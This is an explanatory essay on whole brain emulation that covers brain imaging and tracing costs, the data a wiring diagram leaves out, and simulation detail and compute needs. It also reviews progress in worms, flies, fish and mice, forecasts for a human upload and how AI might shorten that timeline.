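The main early plan for emulating a human brain is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal steps. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

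### Preserving, slicing and imaging the tissue

Ideally, researchers first record how a living animal's neurons respond to sights, sounds and artificial stimulation. They then map the brain, which destroys it. They fill it with chemicals that hold the tissue in place, remove it, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) thick. An electron microscope photographs each section, and software aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional image.

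The sections have to be this thin because the finest nerve fibers, and the synapses where neurons connect, are too small to follow at a resolution much coarser than about 20 nanometers. Clean cuts also become harder as the brain gets bigger. Laboratories routinely get good results with pieces about a millimeter thick, but a human brain is about 140 millimeters wide.

At a resolution of 10 nanometers, a cubic millimeter measures 100,000 voxels (volume elements) on each side and contains 10^15 in total. A human brain has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimeters, or 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can read 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions reduce the long-run rate to between 100 and 200 million. The table uses the lower figure.

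| | Volume (cubic mm) | Data at one byte per voxel | Time for one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (whole body) | 0.002 | 2 terabytes | 6 hours |
| Fruit fly brain | 0.04 | 40 terabytes | 5 days |
| Zebrafish larva brain | 0.08 | 80 terabytes | 9 days |
| Mouse brain | 500 | 0.5 exabytes | 160 years |
| Human brain | 1.2 million | 1.2 zettabytes | 380,000 years |

At this rate, twenty microscopes could image a mouse brain in eight years, or in four years at 200 million voxels a second each. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of about five years for the same number of machines. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 to 38,000 microscopes. Only a handful of facilities worldwide now have more than one such microscope.

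Storage is the easier problem. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail, about one cubic millimeter, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would produce about 1.6 zettabytes, which is close to the calculated 1.2 zettabytes and about a tenth of the world's storage capacity in 2025. But compression software has shrunk such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the 1.2 zettabytes to about 9 exabytes, which the largest data-center companies could store.

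Coarser images would save a lot of time, because doubling the width of a voxel cuts the number of voxels to an eighth. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometers, which is far too coarse to show synapses. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimeter a minute, and at that speed the whole brain would take just over two years.

Expansion microscopy is a more promising alternative. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, so that a cheaper light microscope can show details it would otherwise blur. In 2025 one team enlarged mouse brain samples about 16-fold and traced the neurons about as accurately as with an electron microscope. The team imaged only 17 million voxels a second, but used a standard instrument not built for speed. The method can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly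 miss.

### Tracing the neurons

Next, software has to work out which voxels belong to which neuron. A fiber one millimeter long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometers apart, and a mistake in any of them can cut the fiber in two or join it to the wrong cell. People then look for these errors and correct them.

AI has made this much quicker. In an early project on the fly brain, each neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. In FlyWire, the project that mapped a whole female fly brain in 2024, each took about 19 minutes. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting just the nearby branches of one large cell in the cortex takes about 40 hours.

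If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain took that long, the corrections would require 1.7 billion years of full-time work. Most would take less time, since 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. A new AI system called PATHFINDER has reportedly made correction 84 times as fast on high-quality images, but the same calculation still gives 20 million years of work. Mapping a human brain is practical only if software makes correction by people almost unnecessary.

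Another approach gives each neuron a kind of barcode. The research organization E11 Bio used viruses to make neurons in mice produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Two pieces of fiber with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is damaged. Automatic tracing with these barcodes was eight times as accurate as tracing with a single color. But the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron before the brain is preserved, and one of the best viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. To emulate a human this way, doctors would have to alter neurons throughout a living person's brain.

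### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many places. It doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another, and it often gives only limited evidence of whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. It also leaves out most of the ion channels, the gates that determine when a cell fires. Many maps miss gap junctions, where electricity passes directly between cells.

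Neurons also influence cells they don't touch. In the worm *C. elegans*, a team led by Francesco Randi activated neurons with light and recorded how others in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that drift to distant cells. More than 300 of these chemicals in the worm are neuropeptides, whose effects can last from seconds to hours.

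To learn, an emulation would also need the rules by which experience changes each synapse. The images might show how large a synapse was when the brain was preserved, but they don't show those rules. An emulation with fixed connections might recall the past and answer questions, but it couldn't form lasting new memories.

Some of the missing information may be recoverable. In 2021 researchers measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. If similar rules hold for other properties, scientists could learn those rules in small animals and apply them to a human connectome.

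Researchers emulating a human brain would have little choice but to rely on rules learned mostly from other species, because nobody can record a whole human brain in enough detail. No method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice, light scatters too much to show single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimeters, and the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million. In people, a probe inserted during surgery has picked up about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, so researchers could check the rules in people only at a few points.

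### How much detail is enough?

A simple and widely used model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a neuron as a voltage V that drains back to a resting level unless other cells keep raising it:

τ × rate of change of V = resting level − V + input

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and V returns to rest. Suppose τ, which sets how quickly the voltage drains, is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. A steady input of 20 millivolts makes the neuron fire every 28 milliseconds, or about 36 times a second. With an input of 14 millivolts it never fires, so an emulation in which the strength of this neuron's synapses was set 30 percent too low would silence it.

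More detailed models track more of what happens inside the cell.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per millisecond of one neuron's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4–40 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane | Hundreds to over 1,000 |
| Multi-compartment | The same, separately for each part of the cell | Hundreds to over 1,000 for each part |
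| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | Too many to simulate even one whole neuron for a useful time |

Nobody knows what level of detail is enough. Modelling each neuron as two to five compartments may capture much of what its branches do, but some researchers think hundreds could be necessary. A more detailed model also has more parameters to measure, and very different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. A detailed model can therefore match a recording with the wrong parameters and then fail in a new situation.

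This uncertainty makes it hard to tell how much computing power an emulation needs. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for a human brain. A summary accompanying *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the requirement at about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. xAI's Colossus data center, with its first 100,000 chips, could in theory manage over 10^20 low-precision operations a second, and the supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. So if fairly simple models of neurons are enough, existing machines are about the right size. If an emulation needs 10^30 operations a second, it would take about ten billion data centers like Colossus.

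The lower estimates leave out the slow changes in synapses that store new memories, as well as chemical signaling between distant cells. They also assume data can move between chips quickly enough. A simulation typically updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times for each second of brain activity, and for two decades chips have sped up much more than the links between them. Calculating only when a neuron fires could greatly reduce the load, but few standard tools support this.

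A Chinese team has already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. The team used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and each second of brain activity took between one and two minutes to simulate. But the wiring came from medical scans divided into cubes three millimeters wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The team also tuned the model until its activity resembled a volunteer's brain scans. The simulation shows that computers can handle the number of cells, but it is little evidence that they can emulate a person, because the model didn't reproduce anyone's actual connections.

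### How would anyone know that it worked?

Researchers can test a brain model by comparing its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it. They can also silence or activate the same neurons in the model and in a living animal and compare the effects, or connect the model to a simulated body and watch how it behaves. Behavior alone is weak evidence, since a program can reproduce a fly's walk through a different mechanism from the one in the fly's brain.

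No model will match a brain exactly for long, because small errors grow and brains are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting differences no larger than the variation between repeated trials in the same brain. This standard is sensible for a fly, because researchers can repeat the same trial many times, but it is much harder to apply to a person's memories and character. The field has no agreed set of tests even for the worm.

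| | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, but still being corrected in late 2025 | About 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Large parts of the brain, but often without separating single cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million |
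| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 |

### How far does wiring alone go in the fly?

The fruit fly has the largest complete brain map. FlyWire's map of a female brain has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (September 2026). An earlier version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counted 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Scientists can now compare the two sexes' wiring, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes another map of about 160,000 neurons that appeared in June.

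In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and they gave every synapse the same strength. That strength was the only number they adjusted, and they set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

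The team then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases, most of which involved feeding or cleaning the antennae. The model also led to the discovery that one type of taste neuron discourages feeding. The result is impressive for a model that leaves out so much, and it suggests that wiring largely determines some simple responses.

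But Shiu's team chose circuits that scientists already understood well and that respond only briefly. In the model, every neuron is silent until it is stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, no slow chemical signals and no learning.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), 139,255 simulated neurons made the body walk, turn and groom itself, but the virtual fly cannot form memories. The article also reports a "behavior accuracy" of 91 percent, but this may not be a measurement of the virtual fly, because Shiu's earlier test, which involved no body, produced the same figure. Shiu, who also helped to write the 2025 report on brain emulation, owns shares in Eon.

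Whether such a model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. The 2025 report requires at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons, and the summary on its website requires 95 percent. Shiu's model included about 91 percent. A model could pass either threshold and still lack something important, such as the ability to learn.

### Why is the worm still unsolved?

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Its nervous system has about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, and any modern laptop could run a model of it. Forty years later, nobody has built an emulation of the worm that the field accepts as complete.

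The best attempts to simulate the worm C. elegans reproduce a small part of its behavior. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, the body sent no information back to the nervous system. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added this feedback. Its 136 neurons control a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical as real worms do. Real worms also learn which smells mean food, search for mates and sleep.

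The 1986 map combined parts of several worms, including a larva and a male, so it wasn't a complete map of any one animal. Later work found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two genetically identical worms. The voltage in most of the worm's neurons rises and falls smoothly rather than in simple pulses, so a model has to capture how each cell responds to many levels of input. BAAIWorm's cell models could be checked against direct recordings from only five neurons, and the rest were inferred from groups of similar cells. No model so far includes the neuropeptides that carry many of the signals Randi's team measured.

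For most of those forty years, scientists could not have collected the missing data. They first used light to control a worm's neurons in 2005, and they still struggle to follow individual cells as the animal bends and crawls. A purely statistical approach would also need much more data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

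Few people have tried to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, and by late 2025 no large institute had taken it on.

The failure to emulate the worm is therefore strong evidence that emulation takes more than a wiring diagram, but weak evidence that it is impossible. The failure also looks worse than it is, because people judge worm models by everything a worm does, a standard that no fly model has met either.

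### Fish and mice

The zebrafish larva is the best animal for testing whether wiring and activity together are enough, because it is a vertebrate with a transparent brain. Researchers have recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, and in 2025 they were reconstructing the same fish's connectome. A benchmark called ZAPBench gives programs ten seconds of the recording and scores how well they predict the next thirty. One program trained only on the recording predicted short periods fairly well, but its longer forecasts were poor when the fish faced a situation that was not in the training data. Training on two other fish didn't help.

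Knowing the wiring has already improved predictions for part of the fish's brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a region that helps hold the eyes steady. Their very simple model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish, so at least some rules carry over from one individual to another.

The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimeter of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the outgoing fibers of only about 1,700 neurons. Many of the connections in such a small block lead to cells outside it, so researchers who model it have to invent much of its input.

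A brain model can match some measurements well and still be wrong about others. The Allen Institute built a model of the mouse's visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. It reproduced typical firing rates and many cells' preference for movement in a particular direction, and other laboratories later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But it got the pattern of electric currents across the cortex wrong. To correct this, researchers had to change the strengths of its connections and add signals that return from other areas.

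A 2025 model by Wang and colleagues did better at prediction by ignoring the wiring. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 mouse neurons, and it could predict how cells would respond to films the mice had not seen. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation, since its internal steps need not resemble the brain's.

The next projects aim to map about 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. In the human sample of one cubic millimeter, software found about 16,000 cells, and people had fully corrected its reconstructions of 104 of them by the time the data was released.

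## When might a human mind be uploaded, and could AI bring it forward?

Forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain range from the early 2030s to well into the next century. Neuroscientists mostly expect a long wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 and asked when the first worm, mouse and human would be emulated. It defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behavior is indistinguishable from the original's. The table gives the median answers.

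| | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date of 2125 for humans is approximate, because respondents picked years from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could therefore mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The response rate was also low, at 12 percent of the memory specialists the team contacted and 7 percent of a larger group of neuroscientists.

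The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. The median respondent was 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200. But the median respondent gave only a 62 percent chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memories even in theory, given a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. Some respondents may have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave their dates. If so, the dates are too early as unconditional forecasts.

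Without recordings from the same animal, the figure fell from 62 percent to 40 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one for people, because nobody can record a whole human brain.

### A model with four requirements

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 plan for brain emulation, used a simulation to estimate when it might arrive. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assumes that an emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. In each of 100,000 runs, the simulation drew random values for these requirements and recorded when the last one was met.

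Sandberg chose the ranges himself. He assumed that the project would spend between $1 million and $1 billion on its computer, and that serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take another ten years, give or take ten. He treated the time needed for the neuroscience as much more uncertain, with a spread of 30 years.

The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040, roughly when Kurzweil expected the technology for uploading. These figures leave out the 20 percent of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. With those included, the chance of an emulation reaches 50 percent in the early 2070s.

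The median date changes less than the chance of success when the model's inputs change. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but 51 percent of the runs failed. Many runs fail because the model assumes that computing will eventually stop getting cheaper. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that prices in the model come close to their floor too early, by about 2040.

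Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the main runs of Sandberg's model, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With the AI boom, Anthropic now spends almost ten times the model's largest budget on computing in a single quarter, so neuroscience is more likely to cause the delay than it was in the model. Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflect "the author's own guesses".

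### Dates from 2026

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives much earlier dates than the neuroscientists. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the first human emulation to the late 2090s.

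Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulations would probably be generic, without any individual's memories or personality. Uploading a particular person's mind would come later.

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal", although it has no long-term memory. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the company had to decide which brain signals would drive which movements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. According to TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), the company's co-founder expects people to move their minds to the cloud in five to ten years.

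These dates deserve little weight. Eon was raising money when it announced them, and a mouse emulation by early 2028 would need a wiring map that nobody is close to finishing. Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, points out that another team needed nine years to map part of a mouse's visual system. A US National Institutes of Health program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Even Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, objected to the publicity, complaining in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that viral posts let astonishing claims avoid scientific scrutiny.

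Google's brain-mapping team is more cautious. Januszewski and Jain wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach".

### Why the wait is long

The cost of a wiring map is one reason, though it is falling quickly. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks down a Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $300 million, and aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer would cost another $800 million. Correcting the computer's mistakes by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the corrections would take about 100,000 person-years.

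Most of the hoped-for savings come from removing that step. Payne, who runs E11 Bio, which labels neurons with protein barcodes, predicts that the cost will fall at least 100-fold, with a complete mouse map by the end of 2029. In a proposal for IFP, an American policy institute, he and his co-authors suggest that a mouse map could soon cost nearer $30 million, and they ask the US government for $150 million to map five small mammals. These estimates come from people who would do the work, and they depend on software that has not yet been proven on a whole mammal brain. Januszewski and Jain say that people still have to spend years checking even a fly map.

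A human map would cost far more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price could fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be $86 billion for a human. Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is more than he budgets for the entire emulation, so his forecast for the late 2040s depends on costs continuing to fall.

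Data on how the neurons behave will be harder to get than the map. Schons writes that in the 1980s scientists could record perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements per second. They can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. If this rate keeps doubling about every three years, as it has since the 1980s, it will be high enough to record a whole mouse brain in the early 2050s and a whole human brain around 2080. Zanichelli and colleagues found a similar pace, with about a hundredfold gain since 2008.

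But that pace can't continue with present methods, because light doesn't reach neurons deep in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from mammals to stay incomplete for the foreseeable future, and they want researchers to learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry. Work on such predictions is at an early stage. Carboncopies helps run a competition with a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain, and nobody has won it.

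Emulation research is short of money partly because a half-finished emulation is hard to sell. AI companies could charge for chatbots and coding assistants long before they had anything like AGI, and used the revenue to build better models. The IFP proposal argues that no drug company could capture most of the benefit of an openly published brain map, and that university laboratories can't easily put dozens of engineers on one five-year goal. Schons hopes brain models will replace some experiments in mental health research, but they would first have to be much more accurate than any model so far. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, estimates that spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

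Work on human brains also needs ethical approval. The first brains would probably have to come from donors who had died, which would rule out most of the recordings and genetic labels that researchers use in animals.

### How much could AI shorten the wait?

AI is already reducing the largest cost in the Wellcome budget, which is correcting errors in the tracing of neurons. Google's researchers recently made their tracing software faster and more accurate by training it on artificial neurons. If AI could do all the correction, a mouse map would cost about $1 billion instead of $8 billion to $22 billion, even without cheaper microscopes.

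AI could also help with the missing data. A program trained on many neurons whose structure and activity are both known might predict the activity of other neurons from their structure alone. There is some evidence that wiring maps can support this kind of work. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish in which researchers combined a wiring map with other data to explain how part of the brain learns.

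Cheap scientific labor could matter even more in a field of fewer than 500 people. A company that ran a thousand copies of an AI as good as a typical researcher would triple the workforce. Those copies could design experiments, write simulation software and search for mistakes around the clock.

Schons nevertheless doubts that AI will change his dates much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. For example, if AI eliminated the 7 to 15 years of correction in the Wellcome plan, imaging would still take five years unless somebody built more microscopes.

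*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI could do all the thinking but still had to wait for chemistry, cells and machines.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check the result | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2–4 months |
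| Total, if the steps don't overlap | 7–20 months |

The first step is slow because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches, one to find the rules and another to test them. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Detailed simulations of synapses could replace some of the experiments, but each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

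A mouse brain has to be scanned before a human one because a mistake in a human scan would be permanent. The scan destroys the brain, so if the team found afterwards that it had failed to label an important protein, it could not scan that brain again.

Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Doing it in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines there are. These estimates assume a microscope that nobody has yet built, with the speed of one existing design and the sharpness of another. The essay's author doubts that a superintelligence would find a fundamentally different way to scan, but admits not trying very hard to think of one.

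*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives six months as the most optimistic total and more than a year as more realistic, though its summary suggests several years. Several years seems safer, since the shorter estimates need nearly everything to work the first time. The figures are also rough because, according to the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the detailed calculations.

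Even several years would be a very short wait compared with the neuroscientists' forecast. If AI surpasses the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel expects, somebody could emulate a human brain in the 2030s. The largest AI companies could afford the essay's budget of around $10 billion. If AI stalls well short of expert level, Schons's dates or the neuroscientists' are better guides. The date of the first upload therefore depends more on when superintelligence arrives than on any current trend in neuroscience.

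The hardest step to speed up with AI would be testing whether the emulation stays like the original. Researchers can compare how a mouse and its emulation react to a sound within seconds, but to find out whether the two still learn alike after a year, they have to keep the mouse for a year. Small errors in the emulation's rules for learning could matter a lot, since drugs and sleep loss can change a person's mood and memory without altering most of the brain's wiring. The essay compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to a person on long-term medication who is recognizable but has a changed personality.

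Whether even a perfect copy would continue the person's life is a separate, philosophical question, and for now so is whether the copy would be conscious. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is "a category error", while Eon's founders believe that an accurate enough emulation would have the original's feelings and memories.

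### What if emulations came first?

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* reverses the usual order. In it, people learn to emulate brains before they can build human-level AI in any other way, and the emulations, or "ems", cause the takeoff.

The first scan would be extremely expensive, but each further copy would cost only the computer it ran on. An employer could scan one outstanding engineer and run a million copies. Hanson supposed that a typical emulation would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it could do a year's work in about nine hours. Some would design better chips and more efficient emulation software, so the same money would pay for more emulations. Hanson thought the economy might then double every month or so.

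This is much the same feedback loop as in an AI-driven intelligence explosion, but it requires cheap hardware rather than an understanding of intelligence or smarter workers. In Sandberg's model, if computing power is the last requirement to arrive, $1 million pays for at most one emulation at first, and the change is gradual. If neuroscience comes last, computers have become cheaper in the meantime, and the same money might pay for hundreds of emulations at once. In some runs it paid for billions, though Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those.

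Hanson expected emulations to come before AI. That made sense if AI was at least a century away, as he concluded from his poll of AI experts, because an emulation in the 2060s would have come decades earlier. Language models have removed most of the support for that view. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, while nobody has fully emulated a worm. The neuroscientists' median date of 2125 is even later than 2116, AI researchers' most recent median date for machines that could do every human job.

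The forecasts overlap a little. Schons's date, the late 2040s, is close to 2050, the median date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, although this compares an optimistic forecast with a median one. For emulation to come first, as in Hanson's order, emulation research would have to go well and AI would have to progress more slowly than it has recently.

Emulations would also struggle to compete with AI that already existed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or 40 to 200 times as much as a well-paid professional's time. If computing prices halved every two years, the gap with the professional would close in about 11 to 15 years, but AI would become cheaper too.

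The essay also estimates that emulations could run at most about five times as fast as people, because all the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain activity. At ten times human speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds per step, but the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. Hanson's thousandfold speedup would require very different hardware.

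A long worldwide ban on advanced AI could still let emulations come first, but it would also deprive researchers of much of the AI help that could speed up their work on emulation.
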